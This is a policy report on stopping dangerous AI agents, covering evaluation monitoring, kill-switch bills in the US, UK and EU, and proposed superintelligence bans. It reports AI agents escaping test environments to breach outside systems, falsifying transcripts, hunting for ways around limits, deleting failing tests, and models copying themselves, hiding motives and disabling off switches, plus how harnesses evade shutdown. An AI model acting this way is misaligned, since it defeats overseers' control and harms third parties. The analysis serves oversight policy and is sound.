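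Monitoring by software is much faster. OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company responsible for the attack ran this test after the event, but Anthropic likewise concluded that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies had left such safeguards off because they couldn't measure how well a model hacks if it refused to hack. But a monitor can allow hacking within the test and still stop agents from leaving it. Anthropic has since built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

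An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI's software raised an alert and people investigated, but the run continued. A safer rule would pause the agents automatically until a named person cleared them. A false alert would then delay the work by some hours. The monitor should also use records that agents can't alter, given the falsified transcripts.

Reading a random sample of transcripts is much less effective. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a breach, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

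Limits set in advance, such as blocking internet access, listing the systems an agent may attack and capping its running time, cause the least delay during the run. Some take very little effort. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But limits can fail. OpenAI's two days of repairs in July fixed some weaknesses but left another that agents soon found. Limits can also make a task impossible, which led many of OpenAI's agents to start looking for ways around them. Developers should check that each task is possible within its limits, and give agents an acceptable way to report when it isn't.

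Narayan told Parliament that existing best-practice controls and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The claim is convincing for Anthropic, whose test machines had an open internet connection that nobody had checked. It is less certain for OpenAI, whose agents exploited a previously unknown weakness and whose staff had already allowed a run to continue after an alert.

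Stopping mechanisms need testing too. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Developers could adapt the Spanish guide's "forced error" test by planting a harmless but forbidden action in a run, then timing how long the software and staff take to stop the agent.

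## Who could order an AI system to be stopped?

An organisation that uses an AI system can halt its own copy, the developer can suspend the model for everyone it serves, and a government can order either of them to act if the law allows it. The EU already has the power to take general-purpose models off its market. The main US and UK proposals for emergency shutdown powers had not become law by December 2026.

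### What the law already allows

An employer needs no special permission to switch off its own hiring software, and Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build in a way to stop them. Stopping an agent can be harder. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. In September 2026 two members of the US House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, presents the bill as a way for businesses and agencies to find and stop dangerous agents in their own networks.

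In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

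The US government therefore stopped two models without a shutdown law. But export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict who may use a model rather than what it may do. They might not stop a dangerous model that only American staff were using inside the company.

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant halting training and all copies of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions, but not other people's copies of published weights. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement.

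In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making the request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

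That procedure suits a model whose risks become clear over several weeks, but it is poorly suited to an agent that is already attacking a hospital's computers. The power also covers only the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in Texas, where an agent could still use it to attack European systems. Because the Act excludes most research and testing before release, the Commission would also struggle to use Article 93 against an unreleased model.

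### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop its AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules.

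One of the bill's two coverage tests is whether the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and the chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is close to California's threshold. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy twice as much, and a developer could train a model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The computing limit therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, even though the models have not become safer.

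Under the other test, the company must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. This test is narrower than those in the state laws, which count all of a company's revenue. If "such technology" means one model, a model launched in February 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and the bill would not cover it until 2028 at the earliest. By then the developer might have replaced it. If the phrase means all of the company's large models, this gap in coverage mostly disappears. CISA could settle the question, because it would have to update both definitions every year.

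Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

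- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

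Only the item on deaths and damage requires anyone to suffer harm, and its thresholds are far lower than California's 50 casualties and $1 billion. The item on loss of control is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault might qualify, since nobody intended it to delete the test. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary couldn't lawfully shut down a model over one deleted test. But the company would apparently have to report it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents overstepping.

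Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, 24 days after the compromise began. A department that relied on these reports would usually learn of an attack too late to stop it.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown. Once ordered to shut down a model, the company would have to preserve its weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify its compliance. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be able to afford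 to defy an order for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably be a stronger threat than the penalties.

### The testing exclusion

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would therefore apply to a case like the Hugging Face breach, which started in an internal evaluation. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach, but the exclusion was not a response to the breach, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the breach was public.

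One could reasonably argue that the exclusion ends when an agent gets out of the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on their test tasks. The coverage test also requires that a model has been offered to others, and OpenAI had not yet offered the unreleased model that did most of the damage. The commercial model that also took part would be easier to cover.

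Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke bad behaviour to learn about it. Legislators could limit the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment. An attempt to disable a simulated off switch would then be an ordinary test result, but a break-in at another company during a test would count as an incident.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which may improve the bill's chances. The FRONTIER Act, a wider House bill, also contains a suspension power. In the Senate, talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett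 and Gold, 2026).

### The AI Emergency Button Act

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast track that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

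Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. Neither bill had become law by December.

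The decision could be left with the company, whose engineers can see what the model is doing and act within minutes. But a company that stops a popular model loses revenue and may face claims from customers. Unless it is liable for the harm it fails to prevent, it has a financial reason to wait. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, although no paying customers depended on it.

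### The UK proposal

In the UK, backbenchers have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring large data centres under cyber regulation for the first time. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the version from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available.

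The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The amendment sets no casualty or damage figures, so it would leave more room for judgement than H.R. 9917, though it requires much more serious harm.

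In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti claims the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that backed the amendment. The amendment's text doesn't clearly support this claim, because it covers systems that a data centre has made available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and a secret model in training has not been made available to either.

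The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tabled a shutdown amendment in the House of Lords in September. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he described it as a last resort and a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system. He also argued that the government lacked a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, but drafting them during an attack would take valuable time.

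The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, because blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) makes the same objection about systems built in the United States.

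This is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power to stop AI worldwide, but the amendment had a narrower purpose. Ministers could stop an agent that was attacking the electricity network from a data centre near London, whatever happened in California, but not one running in Virginia.

In October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers chose to investigate incidents before seeking a power to stop them. In *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, Martin (2026) gives 24 November as the date of a major vote on the Bill. If peers voted for a shutdown clause, the House of Commons would still have to accept it.

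| Measure | Who decides | What it can stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Organisation using the system | One high-risk system | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Developer or computing-cluster operator | Training and models under its control | Vetoed in 2024 |
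| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large commercial models | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | Advanced models sold in the US | Fast track blocked; not law |
| UK shutdown amendments | Government minister | Data centres and AI systems | Opposed by the government; not law |

### What a shutdown can reach

A developer can cut off a model that runs only on servers it controls, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall published weights. H.R. 9917 doesn't seem to cover a company that only publishes weights, because the bill applies to those who operate a system and offer access to it.

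An agent can also keep running after it loses access to the model it started with. The program around the model, often called a harness, holds the agent's instructions and passes the model's output to its tools. If one company cuts off access, the harness can send the same instructions to another company's model or to an open-weight model on a rented server. A shutdown order against one developer might delay the agent by only a few seconds. To stop the agent, officials would have to find the harness or get several providers to block its access.

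A capable model might also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. These attempts are much weaker evidence than a successful escape, but they are a good reason to keep the stopping mechanism outside the model's reach, for example by cutting power to the server, which doesn't require the model's cooperation.

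Stopping an AI system suddenly can also do harm. If a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first and the model is shut off overnight, staff have to sort the patients themselves, possibly with too few people on duty. A power company could have a similar problem if it used the same model to predict demand. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's article that a switch could become a source of disruption "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says in the same article that smaller companies are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models.

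Supporters can accept most of these objections and still want the power to order a shutdown. Guccione thinks a switch would not address every risk but would set an emergency baseline for developers. Stopping the hosted copies of a model might end an attack that depends on them, and would at least leave defenders with fewer agents to deal with. Much of the benefit comes from preparation, because a company that has practised a shutdown knows which servers to stop and whom to warn. The objection that a switch can't stop everything is therefore strongest against politicians who present it as a complete solution.

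### Misuse by a government

A government could also use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, or against a service that its opponents use to organise before an election. H.R. 9917 leaves some room for this because its definition of loss of control is so broad that an official who wanted a pretext could probably find an incident that fits it.

The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. After an incident, the Secretary could include such suspensions in an emergency order. The company could appeal, but the bill gives the suspended user no right to do so. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

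Sobel's amendment has better political checks, because the minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Even so, the UK Bill has already raised concerns about executive power. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* finds that the Bill favours ministers over scrutiny, and Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the government's October clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

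### Triggers, appeals and drills

A workable power to stop an AI system would need triggers that officials can observe quickly. It should allow a short pause if an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, ignores a stop command or copies its weights to outside servers, whether or not the developer has released the model. A longer shutdown should require stronger evidence, because the disruption grows by the hour.

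Suppose stopping a model costs its users $10 million an hour, and there is a 5% chance that the model is about to cause $10 billion in damage. If a stop would prevent half of that damage, it would save $250 million on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion), so a stop of up to 25 hours is worthwhile. A three-day stop would cost $720 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 14.4%. Officials could pause the model for a few hours on weak evidence and use that time to investigate whether a three-day stop is justified.

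Appeals have to be quick without delaying the stop. Under H.R. 9917, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the order has no expiry date, so an order based on a weak case could keep a model offline until the court acts. If orders lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended them, the government would have to justify keeping the model offline.

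Under Sobel's amendment, the High Court could cancel requirements and award compensation. However, this route covers steps that ministers take to enforce the rules, such as closing a building. An operator that obeyed the original direction would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Compensation for mistaken orders should cover that operator too, because otherwise a company would have less protection if it cooperated than if it resisted.

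The amendment has stronger requirements for drills than H.R. 9917. It would require data centres to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises and set up secure channels for receiving orders. H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down but doesn't expressly require them to practise, although CISA might add this in its rules. OpenAI's automatic kill switch failed in September, so it would be unwise to assume that an untested one works.

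A useful drill would measure how long the developer takes to stop every hosted copy, and whether a hospital can keep working with an earlier model or on paper. It should also include a fake order. A criminal impersonating the minister could use the shutdown system to cut off the hospital's software, so staff need to be able to reject a false order as quickly as they obey a real one.

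## What would it mean to keep AI under sovereign human control?

In AI policy, politicians use "sovereignty" to mean a state's control over the chips, data and models it depends on. They also use it to mean that humans, and the governments they elect, have the final authority over what AI systems do. Supporters of a ban on artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, mostly have the second meaning in mind, but they often borrow the language of national independence.

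### Control of supply and final authority

Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes how governments are trying to control their own supply of AI. South Korea is supporting five groups of companies that aim to build a Korean model, and Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024. No country can do this entirely alone, because Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML has 90% of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Many "sovereign" projects therefore run on American or Chinese equipment.

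Sovereignty over AI can mean independence from foreign suppliers or human authority over decisions, and a state can have one without the other. If a country trains a model on its own chips and lets it award welfare payments that no official checks, it depends on nobody abroad but has given up human authority over the payments. A neighbour that rents an American model and has officials decide every case keeps humans in charge, but the service could disappear overnight, as Claude Fable 5 did in June.

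The two aims can also conflict. A government that wants its own frontier model has a reason to build one quickly, which adds a competitor to the race that supporters of human control want to slow down.

Campaigners combine the two meanings when they argue for a shutdown power. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote on X that the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down threats from its own soil, as Computer Weekly reported. The Labour MP Alex Sobel made the same case in a post called "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch", which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* cites. In September 2026 he told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that "we need to take back control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

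Territory links the meanings, since a state is hardly sovereign if there is something on its soil that nobody controls. But even with a shutdown power, a government couldn't switch off a British model that someone had copied to servers abroad.

### The UK bill and its definition of superintelligence

Sobel was introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. The government refused, but it was considering narrower measures against national-security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the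 bill's second reading for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

The bill Sobel introduced has the same main elements as ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*: a ban, restrictions on the steps that lead to superintelligence, criminal penalties and a duty to seek a worldwide agreement. The definition Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill differs from the draft's by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". The section numbers and details below come from the draft.

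Under section 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the "relevant human authorities". These are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition doesn't depend on intelligence, so courts don't have to compare machines with human minds and can focus on what the campaigners fear. But a fairly simple hacking program might qualify if it could adapt to defences and disable police computers across the country. A tool that a foreign spy agency steered at every step could also count, because the system doesn't have to act alone. ControlAI's earlier definition, in its shutdown amendment, was narrower because it covered only systems that could "autonomously" compromise national security, and also escape human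 oversight and upend international stability.

The list of human authorities omits Parliament and the courts. If a system could rig a general election, prosecutors would have to show that it subverted the government or the police, even though voters and Parliament would be the obvious victims.

### Precursors and the perfunctory human

Sections 4 to 6 cover the "precursors" to superintelligence, which are resources, skills and "accelerants" (research goals that would bring it closer). The authorities could monitor and restrict these precursors before anyone had built a superintelligent system.

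The only resource on the initial list is computing power from specialised AI chips. The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers, which would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use, and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law. Unlike California's SB 53, the draft has no compute threshold.

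The four skills are hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system has it "independently". Under section 5(4), this means the system can exercise it when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", when the human only supplies resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or when the human otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps. For example, a worker who opens a bank account because an AI agent told him to is only carrying out the agent's plan, whereas a security tester who chooses the target and method of attack is directing the system.

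This test resembles the one for meaningful involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it depends on what the system can do. If a model could break into a network without a competent supervisor, adding one would change nothing under the draft. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by promising that an engineer would watch its hacking model. The drawback is that ordinary products may also qualify. For example, a trading program that earned enough to rent its own servers might have the skill of acquiring money.

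The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against "material" improvements in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills in training, and manage other abilities that could carry over to them. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats the rules address and why they go no further than necessary.

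### The ban on automated AI research

Section 14 would make it an offence to work intentionally on automated AI research. Burnham has since described such research as a "tipping point", because AI might improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

The offence covers AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A scientist could lawfully ask a model to write the code for an experiment she had designed, but she would probably break the law if she set up an agent to choose, run and learn from 200 experiments overnight.

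But section 6, which defines material autonomy, doesn't repeat the "nominal or perfunctory" test. The scientist might keep the research legal by clicking "approve" on 200 proposed experiments in ten minutes without reading any of them. A court could interpret approval more strictly, but it would be safer to apply the section 5(4) test here too.

### Penalties in the UK draft

People who developed or deployed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $2 billion, more than three times the maximum EU fine for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the models, data and hardware involved. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties.

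Prosecutors would have to prove only that a developer was reckless, not that it intended to build superintelligence. A court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, and would then ask whether a reasonable person would have gone ahead.

An employee who took part, such as an engineer, would also be guilty unless she could show that she had no such intention, couldn't reasonably have known what the work contributed to, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft would soften this by requiring the government to protect whistleblowers and set up a scheme for people who report accidental results after taking precautions.

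### The US ban

On 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel introduced his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a US ban on artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, calls the ban "forthcoming legislation". The right-hand column of this table follows the sponsors' summary.

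| | UK draft | Sanders–Casar summary |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Can seriously damage UK security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Other advanced AI | Precautions against dangerous skills; ban on automated AI research | Pause until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process |
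| Individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Companies | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a worldwide ban | International agreements, work with allies and export controls |

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a definition that includes systems that only "match" human performance. A model that writes software, translates dozens of languages and passes professional exams arguably already does. On this reading, the bill would ban products that millions of people use every day, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is closer to the UK definition and much easier to defend as a permanent limit.

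The pause also makes the US proposal stricter. The UK draft would let developers continue work that didn't improve the four skills or automate AI research, but Sanders and Casar would stop all advanced development until the new agency was ready. If Congress delayed the agency's budget for two years, the pause could last that long.

In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency". Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can make such a declaration with legal effect. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), and Gioino expects a Senate majority to back him by then. The bill would still need to pass the House and get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

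### Regulators, guardrails and declarations

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), after a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The declaration supports a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It also calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and opposes designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

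A conditional ban answers the objection that a permanent one would forbid superintelligence even after someone had made it safe. But the declaration doesn't specify who would determine whether scientists agree, or whether public support would be shown by a poll, an election or a referendum. It has no legal force, and its signatories endorse only the "spirit" of its principles.

In a report of 18 November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a regulator with powers to stop dangerous AI work, but did not propose banning superintelligence by name. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary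 session. The regulator's powers would apply during development, so they could cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if its developer worked in the UK.

Burnham responded to similar fears on 30 November by calling for international agreement on four "guardrails". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

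The guardrails are goals, and Burnham has not proposed penalties for missing them. Governments could sign a text saying that humans must remain in control and still disagree about whether an agent that works on its own for ten hours is under control. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish technical standards for discussion, which might settle some of these disagreements.

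G20 members may find it hard to agree on anything stricter. In early September they all endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. A compact on testing standards could fit with those principles, but a worldwide ban with its own inspectors would be much harder to reconcile with them.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control one kind of decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. This was relatively easy to accept because both countries already had a human chain of command for it, and neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel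 doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could help if an AI agent in one country attacked the other and each government suspected the other of ordering the attack.

### Banning what nobody can yet measure

When peers asked about superintelligence in January 2026, the government answered that how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it were still debated, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a similar problem with the US bill, which would require regulators to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

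The UK definition depends on what a system "can" do, so someone would have to test a model to find out whether it could overcome the armed forces. A model that passed the test would already be illegal and possibly out of control. The campaigners therefore propose regulating the precursors, which people can measure now.

That works better for computing power than for skills. Suppose a model breaks into 15 of 50 simulated networks and its successor breaks into 20. The success rate has risen from 30% to 40%, but if the tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 percentage points:

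√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.095.

Chance could easily explain a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 networks, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, so the improvement would be clear. Under the draft, an improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful on the available evidence. Official test thresholds would count as evidence but wouldn't be decisive, so two experts could disagree about whether a developer had met a condition for a life sentence.

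Courts apply some standards without a number, such as recklessness, and waiting for a perfect test would be unwise when the system might resist being tested. But the draft bans improvement from any starting point, so work designed to raise a weak model's success rate from 1% to 5% seems to fall under the same offence as work that raises a strong model's rate from 80% to 95%. Setting a minimum level for each skill would tie the offence more closely to dangerous levels of capability.

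A city ban on superintelligence could be hard to enforce. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 for one in November 2026, but Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she questioned how the city would identify violations and what authority it had, and found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling". Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that it was unenforceable for now but hoped other cities would follow.

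### A ban in one country

The UK government's objection to a shutdown power, that people could still build AI elsewhere, also applies to a British ban. Suppose 20 companies could build superintelligence and two are in Britain. If a ban made both stop, the other 18 could still build it. If both moved to Texas instead, all 20 could still build it, and British inspectors would have lost access to two of them.

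Under the draft Act, a company would commit an offence if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, so it couldn't avoid the offence by keeping its researchers in London and renting chips in Texas. But work done entirely abroad would be legal under the Act.

Campaigners accept that a national ban isn't enough. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every country. If he is right, a British ban alone would protect Britain very little, and its value would depend mostly on whether it persuaded other countries to follow. The draft would therefore require ministers to seek a worldwide treaty and hold an international meeting every six months. It also calls for measures to induce countries outside the treaty to join.

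There is some case for the UK going first. A government that asks others to register their AI chips is more convincing if it already registers its own, and its officials would learn whether the registers work. The UK also has the AI Security Institute and will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls the UK "uniquely well placed" to lead negotiations.

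On China, Miotti says a US ban should come with a policy of preventing and deterring superintelligence everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries. These agreements would be hard to verify. Each government would need confidence that the other had no secret project, and a country that cheated successfully might gain an enormous advantage or lose control of what it had built. The Commons committee advises ministers to pursue a treaty without delaying safeguards at home, which seems sensible.

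### Useful research and the companies' alternative

A hospital might hire a company to train a model that finds weaknesses in its software before criminals do. Finding weaknesses takes much of the same ability as exploiting them. Training designed to make the model materially better at breaking in by itself would count as facilitating superintelligence under the UK draft. Under section 7(3), the company couldn't defend itself by proving that it meant to protect patients.

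The ban on automated research could also affect academics. Programs that search for better model designs or generate training data might be illegal if they chose their own methods, even if they ran on a small university computer. The draft requires the burden of precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but that requirement doesn't apply to the ban.

The government's general position is that it will legislate where necessary "without stifling innovation" (Westminster Brief, 2026). The Commons committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Sobel and Miotti reply that they want to keep AI for medicine, science and defence and stop only systems that nobody can control. That aim is reasonable, but the draft's offences cover more than such systems. Parliament could narrow them by licensing defensive security work and exempting small experiments,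 though it would have to write the exemptions tightly enough that a frontier developer couldn't use them.

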